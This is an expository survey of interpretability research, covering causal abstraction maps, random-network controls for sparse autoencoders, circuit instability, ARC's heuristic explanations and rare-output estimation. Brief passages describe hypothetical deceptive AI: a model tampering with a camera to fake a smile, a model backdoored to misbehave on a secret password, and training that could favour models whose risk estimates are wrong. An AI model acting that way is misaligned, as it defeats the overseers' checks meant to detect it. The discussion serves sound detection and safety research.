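Researchers looking for an algorithm in a larger network need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The usual method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation of the activations and then swaps some of the rotated numbers between runs. A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves the task.

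The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are. It requires every layer to keep enough information to tell all inputs apart, and each possible output must be reachable from some activation in that layer. The network also needs enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activation. It can also encode the algorithm's output after any swap and supply an activation that makes the later layers produce that output. The map then carries out the algorithm while the network only stores the input and produces the output, so a perfect score gives almost no information about how the network normally works.

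The theorem shows that such a map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity. On the task of comparing two pairs of items, linear maps fit much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers, which looks like useful evidence about where the network stores each comparison. Non-linear maps fit almost perfectly in every layer, so their fit doesn't provide that evidence. The most complex map even reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights.

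They found the same problem in language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. The two smallest Pythia models they used never learn this task, but non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with them. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. These models don't meet the theorem's condition that the network solves the task, so the problem also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover.

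As a control, researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If it does equally well there, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned. They can also test the map on cases that differ from its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it fit poorly, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names.

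Restricting the search to linear maps prevents most of this, because a rotation can't work as a lookup table. But the test can then find only linear representations, so it relies on the field's working assumption that networks represent variables linearly. If the search fails, the network may not use the algorithm, or it may represent the variable non-linearly, and the result doesn't show which.

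Researchers still have some reason to start with linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, the fit of the linear map improved roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most complex map fitted almost perfectly from the start. They find this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linearity.

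### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many spots that some were bound to match by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) ran a comparable test on SAEs, training them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. For a sample of features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of the feature, then used it to judge whether marked words in a passage activate that feature. Features from the trained version scored clearly higher in the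 smallest models, but the scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest.

The random transformers had learned nothing, but they still turned each word into a consistent pattern of activations. An SAE can therefore find a direction that responds to one particular word, and a description of it will be accurate. In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word with new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. They also found that features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract.

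The descriptions of the random networks were true, but it would be a mistake to conclude from a good score that the model had learned the feature. A correction for multiple comparisons would have removed the salmon result but would not help here, because the scores were well above chance. Researchers need to run the whole analysis on a random version of the network and report how much better the trained network scores.

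The right network to compare against depends on the claim being tested. Heap and colleagues also randomised all the weights except those that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. A feature that still appears in this network may already have been present in the numbers that represent each token, so finding it would be poor evidence that later layers compute it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons, such as resetting a single block of the network or using a copy from partway through training.

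### Interventions that open an unused route

An intervention can also change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could have one but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

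Suppose the network's three units hold (1, 0, 1) when it processes 1 and (5, 0, 5) when it processes 5. During a run on 1, a researcher takes the part of the activation that lies along the direction midway between the first two units and replaces it with the corresponding part from the run on 5. This changes the activation to (3, 2, 1), and the output, which is twice the second unit plus the third, becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit would have given the same output. The patch works because the first unit differs between the two runs and the second can affect the output, although neither has any role in the normal computation.

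Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. Earlier work had found that one of the model's MLPs contributed little to this task. They used DAS to find a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the order of the names. They then removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, which corresponds to the first unit in the small example. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream that they had other reasons to trust. The table shows how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

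| Location | Whole activation copied | Learned direction only | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, which is a sign that the intervention was misleading. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained without that part.

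In both places, however, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. When changes are small, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In one experiment on film reviews, copying a learned direction moved the model's answer three times as far as copying the whole activation did, so the rest of the activation must have cancelled about two-thirds of the direction's effect. Copying only the learned direction leaves out this opposing part.

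DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards a larger effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input. This removed most of the excess in fourteen models, tested just before the output. Their control is to copy the whole activation at the same location and report both effects. In the GPT-2 example, this would flag both the MLP and the residual stream, so it can't show which of the two directions the model normally uses. Removing the disconnected part is more informative about that.

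### Different examples, different circuit

Researchers often find circuits with a program that scores each connection on many examples, averages the scores and keeps the connections that matter most. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. Unlike poll results, published circuits seldom come with a margin of error.

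They first calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small and found that it varied a lot between inputs, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. Most programs save time by estimating these effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. In those estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

They then resampled the examples 100 times, drawing at random so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 20 connections each with that overlap would share about 14. Overlap was higher, about 0.8, when they generated new examples or reworded the prompts.

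The settings of the search could matter even more. In one task, a model has to complete a date with a later year. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one group of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave a circuit with 10, and the two shared only three connections. Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the examples. The circuits for the name-completion task also differed, but none of them was a good explanation, because they disagreed with the model on about 70% of examples or more.

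As the researchers point out, unstable results don't prove non-identifiability. Some of the variation would disappear with more examples or better estimates, whereas a non-identifiable circuit would remain ambiguous even with unlimited data. Their measure also treats every connection as equally important, so it could miss a stable core. They recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit repeat the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and with different settings, and report the overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

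### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one that works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees, and judges explanations by how well they help people predict and control a network. The dispute over unused routes was partly about this. According to Méloux and colleagues' paper on tiny networks, Zhengxuan Wu and other developers of DAS answered Makelov and colleagues by arguing that the directions DAS finds still allow prediction and control.

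*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that sciences often use several descriptions of the same thing. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither is wrong, and the better one depends on the purpose. This is a good reason not to worry when an SAE with more directions splits one feature into several. It doesn't resolve the problem with the XOR networks, where Méloux and colleagues found conflicting explanations for the same purpose and at the same level of detail.

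Choosing between two explanations makes a practical difference only if their predictions differ in a case someone cares about. Researchers know only that the explanations agree on the cases already tested. The two readings of the later XOR neuron predict different results for a combination that no input produces, but that an edit to the network could force. The two Llama circuits do about equally well overall, but someone who wanted to change the behaviour would target mostly different connections depending on which circuit they used.

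The reply is weakest for claims that something is absent. Even if a circuit fully accounts for a model's honest answers in tests, another mechanism could still produce dishonest answers outside those tests, and the circuit's success is no evidence against that mechanism. To show that a model contains no mechanism for deliberate misbehaviour, researchers have to rule out the alternatives.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that there is one explanation to find, made up of the structures the network has learned. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, not just its outputs. This is a stricter standard than the one the 85 XOR circuits met. But to compare a step such as "OR" with a list of activations, researchers again need a map that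 specifies how the network would represent that step, and a match is weaker evidence for the explanation when they allow more freedom in the map.

### Would a simpler explanation be better?

Researchers could also rank the explanations that pass. Philosophers use the term "explanatory virtues" for qualities, such as simplicity or breadth, that make one explanation better than another that fits equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation describes many observations briefly. They add that brevity isn't enough, because a zip file is also a compressed description but doesn't help anyone understand its contents.

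Preferring simpler explanations helps most in extreme cases. If the map counts as part of the explanation, a short algorithm with an eight-layer map is no longer simple, and most of the alignments with untrained language models look very poor. It is harder to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it.

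In closer cases, a preference for simplicity can be arbitrary. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation, and sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. The smaller Llama circuit is about as accurate as the larger one, but it came from taking the median of the scores instead of their sum and changing another setting. Someone who prefers it for its size may only be preferring those settings.

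Networks also don't necessarily learn the solution that people consider simplest. For example, some use waves to do modular addition. Researchers would have a better reason to prefer simple explanations if they could derive which kind of simplicity training favours. The learning coefficient is a candidate measure, but its link to ordinary training remains unproved.

Choosing the explanation that accounts for the most evidence has worked better. In the dispute over card shuffling, the account that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed in 2024 explained the evidence for both rival accounts, as well as results that neither had covered. Researchers can only make this kind of comparison when they have studied many networks on related tasks, and most circuits in language models have been studied in only one model.

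### Agreement between methods

A third suggestion is to trust results that several methods agree on, but this works only if the methods can fail independently. In Heap and colleagues' experiment, the SAEs scored well on the random networks for both their descriptions and how accurately they reproduced the activations. The second good score added no reassurance, because the random networks had enough structure to produce both. The programs that gave different results for the Llama circuits were all variants of one method, so any agreement among them could have come from a shared error.

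Disagreement is useful too, because it shows which part of a claim depends on the method. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same when researchers change the method, the training run or the model, and adjusting the level of the explanation to match it. They cite a finding that SAEs trained separately on the same model can differ in their individual features but share the larger space those features occupy. In that case, the evidence supports a claim about the space, but not about any particular feature.

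The same approach works for the XOR circuit with 24 readings. The readings differ on which neuron is NAND and which is NOR, but all imply that both neurons become less active as more inputs are 1. This claim is weaker than a list of gates, but anyone can check it directly, and it doesn't depend on where the boundary between 0 and 1 lies.

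## Can an inexact explanation be made precise?

An explanation can pass its tests and still be only roughly right, like ARC's description of the neurons in its 432-weight network. Researchers usually measure the error by running the network. ARC wants to calculate the error instead, using what it calls a heuristic explanation. This is a formal argument that estimates a network's behaviour from its structure without proving the estimate. Researchers can revise the argument when they notice more structure.

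Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, took the idea from how mathematicians guess at facts they can't prove. A whole number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. To estimate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, someone who knows of no connection between the two events can multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln N)². This default is the presumption of independence, and people use it until they notice a connection. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the original estimate by about 30%. For x and x + 1, the first estimate is the same, but one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair in which both are prime.

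### Two neurons that share an input

The same reasoning applies to a small piece of a network. Suppose three independent inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, are each drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). One neuron receives z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and another receives z₂ = (x₂ + x₃)/√2, so z₁ and z₂ are also standard normal. Both neurons apply ReLU, and we want the average product of their activations, h₁ and h₂.

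The average of a standard normal number after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If we have noticed no connection between the neurons, we multiply the two averages to get an estimate of 1/(2π), or about 0.159.

The weights show that both neurons read x₂, which gives z₁ and z₂ a correlation of 0.5. For a correlation of ρ, the average product is

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / 2π,

which is about 0.304 for ρ = 0.5. Noticing one shared input has nearly doubled the estimate, and we didn't have to run the neurons on a single example.

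The correction can also come in stages, as a power series in ρ that begins 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π). The second term raises the estimate from 0.159 to 0.284, and the third raises it to 0.304. Stopping early takes less computation but gives a rougher estimate.

### From one layer to the next

To follow a whole network, we can keep a list of every neuron's mean and a table of covariances. The covariance of two quantities is their average product minus the product of their averages. We can calculate exactly how multiplying by a weight matrix changes the means and covariances. ReLU is harder, because the means and covariances of its inputs don't fully determine those of its outputs. We therefore make a more general presumption, that three or more neurons have no interactions beyond those the pairs imply. This means treating the inputs to ReLU as a joint bell curve, for which there are formulas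 like the one above. We then repeat both steps for each layer.

Suppose a third neuron receives h₁ − h₂ and applies ReLU. The table compares two estimates of its average output with the exact answer.

| Calculation | Variance of h₁ − h₂ | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Presume that h₁ and h₂ are independent | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| Include their covariance, presume a bell curve | 0.391 | 0.249 |
| Exact | 0.391 | 0.199 |

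Including the covariance removes more than half of the error, but the estimate is still 25% too high. A third of the time, z₁ and z₂ are both negative, so h₁ − h₂ is exactly zero, which never happens with a bell curve. A neuron that adds up hundreds of weakly related activations has an input much closer to a bell curve, so the method works better for wide networks than for narrow ones.

In a wide network, dropping the ρ² term is accurate enough for the covariance between two different neurons' outputs, but not for the variance of a single neuron's output. With 256 neurons in a layer, a typical covariance between two different neurons' inputs might be 1/16, and dropping the term would change the covariance of their outputs by only about 2%. For the variance of a single neuron's output, ρ = 1, and the ρ/4 term alone gives 0.25 when the true value is 0.341. Widening the network doesn't reduce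 that error, so ARC's current method calculates such variances exactly.

Tracking only the covariances that seem important can produce impossible results. Christiano and colleagues give the example of three quantities, X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. If we assume it is zero, the variance of X − 2Y + Z is −1.2, and a variance can't be negative. A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a variance of 0.42. Tracking the covariance of every pair avoids the problem for pairs, but the same problem arises for interactions among more variables. The researchers knew of no way to fix it there without an exponential increase in computation.

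They had hoped for a heuristic estimator, a general procedure that takes any quantity and any set of arguments and returns a best guess. They listed six conditions for it. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, an irrelevant argument should not change the estimate, and the estimator should never contradict a proof it has been given. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six.

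### Few coincidences for its length

A good estimate isn't necessarily a good explanation. Suppose a circuit with ten yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 on 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of those inputs. That is strong evidence that the circuit nearly always outputs 1, but it doesn't explain why. The same test would work just as well on a circuit that someone had deliberately made unreadable.

Christiano and colleagues suggest judging an explanation by how much coincidence remains once we have it. Their rough formula is

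quality = log(probability of the behaviour, given the explanation) − length of the explanation.

The circuit has 1,024 possible inputs. If we treat each output as a coin toss, the chance that all are 1 is 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴, so having no explanation scores −1,024 (with logarithms to base 2). Checking every input makes the result certain but takes 1,024 steps, each a small coincidence, so it also scores −1,024. A 50-step argument that proves the result from the circuit's design would score −50. The researchers regard the formula as too crude, because not every step of an argument is equally surprising. But it gives a reason to prefer one explanation over another that passes the same tests, and it penalises a description that merely lists what the network does.

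This standard is useful only if striking behaviour usually has a short explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has a similar principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics should have a reason. In 1853, for instance, Chebyshev noticed that among the primes up to a given number, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to slightly outnumber those that leave 1. Mathematicians found a heuristic reason many decades later.

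ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that the original can always be recovered. For example, a 15-bit circuit might have the property that no input ending in five zeros gives an output ending in five zeros. There are 1,024 such inputs, and each has about a 1 in 32 chance of giving such an output, so we would expect about 32 matches. If the outputs behaved independently, the chance of no matches would be far below one in a trillion. The conjecture, which covers circuits of every size, is that some fast program can confirm this kind of property for every circuit that has it, given a short piece of advice about the circuit. The same program would reject almost all random circuits, whatever the advice. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible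 extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

Reversible circuits are very different from trained networks, so *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes wide random networks as a closer setting. A pattern in a network's outputs is a coincidence only if the outputs for different inputs would otherwise be nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that they are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over standard normal inputs is zero. Plain ReLU doesn't meet this condition because its average is 0.399. Even when a neuron receives unrelated values from two inputs, the product of its activations averages 0.159 instead of zero, which correlates the network's later outputs. Subtracting 0.399 from every activation fixes this.

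### Estimating outputs that almost never happen

ARC has two main uses in mind for heuristic explanations. The first is to estimate how often a model does something very rare. A developer who tries a million prompts will probably miss an output that occurs once in a billion, but users may send many more prompts than the developer tried, and some will search for prompts that cause trouble.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several ways to do this on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often each of 256 chosen tokens would get the highest score on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion runs to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method only 65,536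 runs, few enough that plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more likely and then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as common in the new distribution as in the original counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. One method adjusted the probability of each token separately. The other changed tokens one at a time in a long random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter together.

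Wu and Hilton also used a method based on the presumption of independence. For each random input, they split the model's final activation into two uncorrelated parts, then treated the parts as independent, so that any first part could go with any second. Pairing the parts from 65,536 samples this way gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. As a simple baseline, they also fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

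Both kinds of importance sampling did better than the method based on independence, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Of the two kinds of importance sampling, adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Before scoring a method, the researchers corrected its estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The results show which method's estimates carry the most information, but not how accurate they would be when no true probabilities are known.

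The heuristic method lost this comparison, but Wu and Hilton had a reason to keep working on it. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which is sometimes practically impossible. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, scrambles any input into 256 bits, and no feasible search will find an input that gives a chosen result. But if we presume that the bits behave like independent coin tosses, we can easily estimate that a random input gives that result about once in 2²⁵⁶ tries. A model trained to misbehave only when given a secret password could pose a similar problem.

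The experiments were also simpler than the problem they represent. Every token in the input was independent of the others, and a developer worried about one particular token could simply block it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same range of probabilities with a new estimator that also works on activations instead of searching for inputs.

### The right output for an unusual reason

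The other use is to notice when a model produces a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model that predicts what a camera will show. It might predict a smiling face because someone in the room will be smiling, or because someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a smile when nobody is smiling.

Filan (2023) discussed this plan, called mechanistic anomaly detection, with Mark Xu of ARC. Researchers would explain a behaviour on inputs they trust, then raise an alarm when the explanation no longer accounts for it. In the small network above, we explained the high average product by noting that both neurons take x₂ as an input. Suppose that on new inputs x₂ is stuck at zero while x₁ and x₃ rise and fall together. The product could still be high, but not for the reason we gave, and someone watching only the output would not notice. The alarm can't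 show by itself whether the unusual reason is harmful.

### Reading the answer from the weights

Since 2025, ARC has had a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. This goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, describes it as the claim that researchers should be able to estimate anything they can estimate by sampling at least as well with a method that exploits the network's structure. ARC adds that the method may need information about how training set the weights. Even with that condition, the conjecture is bold, because it would imply that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

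*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* has the strongest results so far. Its method carries means and covariances through the layers, as above, and can also track interactions among three or four neurons. These higher-order quantities, called cumulants, measure how far the activations depart from a joint bell curve. The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks with random weights and checked its estimates against about 17 billion sampled runs.

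In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times better than plain sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times better. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked four-way interactions, although the theory implies that they would outperform it in a wider network. The researchers also proved that, for a fixed depth and high enough accuracy, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which don't include ReLU.

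The theory also predicted that if the method tracks interactions among up to K neurons, the squared error should fall in proportion to 1/widthᴷ, and in wide networks it did. When the researchers removed two corrections required by their analysis, including the exact treatment of variances, the error stopped shrinking with width, as predicted. The theory thus succeeded at the fourth kind of prediction from the first section, the size of an explanation's error, which researchers seldom predict successfully for circuits.

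The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, and estimated how often it would. Sampling allowed 5,695 runs for about the same amount of computation, which reveal almost nothing about an event much rarer than one in 5,695. The new method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, around one in 570,000, and beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

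These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often does worse than sampling when compared by running time, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code. ARC also used its estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### Explanations that guarantee a minimum accuracy

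A heuristic estimate can be wrong if someone has overlooked a connection. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter method, which uses an explanation of a model to prove a minimum accuracy for it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later used this method on the card-shuffling networks.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

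Running such a model on all 16.8 million sequences proves its accuracy, but the number of sequences grows so fast with their length that this soon becomes impossible. A shorter proof has to use the explanation. One proof relies on the model's output being a sum of a few separate paths, so if the model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the mixed sequences built from them. Still shorter proofs also replace parts of the model with approximations.

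A proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so it in effect replaces the unexplained parts with the worst possible values, whereas causal scrubbing replaces them with activations from random inputs. The table gives averages over the 151 models for five of the 102 proof strategies. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of values still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the structure assumed in the proof is right.

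| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the way attention grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without the averaging step described below | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| A cheaper approximation of attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

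The explanation makes it possible to check only the simple sequences, which cuts the work about four-million-fold and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. After that, each further reduction in work lowers the guarantee much more. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the guarantee's fall from 99.9% to 31.6% reflects only what the shorter proofs fail to establish.

The averaging step shows how understanding can improve a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose the margin by which the right answer wins includes two terms that depend on y. When y is 1, the first term is 10 and the second is about −10, and when y is 2 the signs are reversed. The second term also varies by up to 1 for some other reason, so the sum is never below −1. But a proof that takes the worst case of each term separately would add −10 and −11 to get −21, which can't occur because y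 can't be 1 and 2 at once. Someone who knows that the second term depends mainly on y can move its average for each y into the first term before taking the worst cases, which gives −1. In the transformers, this step raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. Several strategies approximate the table of attention scores by its single largest pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Models whose scores came closer to just this pattern tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy. In the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness explained 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations obtained by any method, since a vague or unfaithful explanation will lead to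 a weak bound or a long proof.

### Why small leftovers are costly

Researchers can approximate attention scores very accurately by calculating the whole table and then simplifying it, because the table's largest pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. But calculating the table takes time, so Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the matrices that make it up. Each simplification left only a small error, but they had no explanation of how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst combination in their proof. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

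Suppose a right answer wins by a margin of 5, and 100 small unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. In the worst case, all of them subtract and their total is −10, so a proof can't guarantee the answer. If the signs are independent coin tosses, the margin disappears only when at least 75 terms subtract, which happens about once in 3.5 million cases. In a heuristic argument, we would accept that figure unless we had noticed a reason for the signs to agree. If a hidden common cause makes all the terms subtract together, the worst case happens and the heuristic estimate is badly wrong.

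Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, beyond the errors having no particular reason to line up. If so, better interpretability alone won't make short proofs possible for large models, and they suggest moving from worst-case guarantees to heuristic ones.

### Can it scale to trained networks?

The presumption of independence works most easily on random networks, because researchers draw every weight independently. Training creates the dependencies that the presumption ignores. ARC accepts this and compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, which shows that a claim holds at the start and that each later step preserves it. Every network starts out random, so the remaining task is to update the explanation after each training step. To do that, the method would need to be told which of the many possible higher-order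 interactions had become important. ARC suggests treating the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but doesn't think the idea works quite as stated. The Gross experiments used trained networks, but only ones with one layer and no MLPs, and even there the researchers could not find a much shorter proof for the part of the model that copies numbers.

It may also be impossible for anyone to understand an explanation of a model with billions of weights. ARC replies that nobody needs to understand it. According to *competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it to produce good estimates. This removes one obstacle to explaining large models, but it gives up the human understanding that many researchers want from interpretability. It also fits poorly with preferring short explanations,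 although an explanation the size of the network would still be far shorter than a list of the network's outputs on every possible input.

A calculation also needs a precise description of the inputs and of the event. Users' prompts have no such description, unlike inputs drawn from a bell curve. Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model to generate the inputs. They would define an event like "the model writes buggy code" by asking a language model to look for bugs in the output. These suggestions define the problem formally, but the explanation then has to cover the second model too, and the estimate's relevance depends on how realistic that model's prompts are and how accurate its judgements are.

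Training a model to lower an estimated risk creates another difficulty, because even valid arguments can mislead if someone chooses which ones to present. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we initially estimate their sum as 0. If someone proves that A is 1, we raise the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and our new estimate is further off. With thousands of such terms, a person who reveals only the positive ones can push the estimate very far off. Christiano and colleagues show that letting two opposing sides choose the arguments doesn't always help, but they hope the problem is limited to badly behaved quantities. If it isn't, a training process that rewards low estimates of danger could favour models whose estimates are wrong over models that are safe.

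## Do researchers need a theory to make progress?

ARC's calculations don't yet work for trained networks, and developers keep releasing new models. Most interpretability research proceeds without such a theory, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. The disagreement intensified in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it would work less on SAEs, its leading method until then.

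### A practical test for SAEs

The team tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with a sparse probe, which uses only a few SAE directions that a person can inspect. They expected the sparse probe to do better on kinds of prompts missing from its training examples. An ordinary probe can rely on any pattern that happens to accompany harmful requests in the training set, such as a turn of phrase, and a probe with a few meaningful inputs should be less able to do so.

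Instead, the ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A probe using a single SAE direction could not fit its own training examples. A probe using about 20 directions could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Ordinary probes also got worse when the team trained them on the SAE's rewritten activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the probes needed.

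This task suits ordinary probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. SAEs have done better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. In one project on made-up answers, researchers came across SAE directions that seem to track whether a model knows any facts about a person or thing. Steering along these directions made the model invent answers, or say "I don't know" to simple questions.

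Later tests have given mostly similar results. SAEs seem to detect personal information better than ordinary probes, but they do worse than probes when all the text is in English. Anthropic still called SAEs "a valuable tool" in June 2026. But Shone and Dunlap's steering results suggest that plain neurons can serve some of the same purposes without a second network.

The episode also showed how little researchers had learned from the usual measures of SAE quality. They mostly tracked how much a model's loss rose when an SAE's output replaced the real activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that these figures looked better than they were. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in loss take far more training compute. Bushnaq estimated that the best SAEs of the time usually did at least as much damage as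 the one tested on GPT-4, and in some cases as much damage as cutting training compute a hundredfold. Researchers also couldn't convert the rise in loss into a share of features missed. An SAE that captured only a tenth of a model's features might still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. A theory of what the error means would have helped. Without one, the DeepMind team learned more from a single practical task than from months of improving the measure.

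### Judging methods by tasks

The team drew a general lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025). They recommend that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then find a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They also suggest trying the simplest methods first, including reading what a model writes while it reasons, and turning to complex ones only when those fail.

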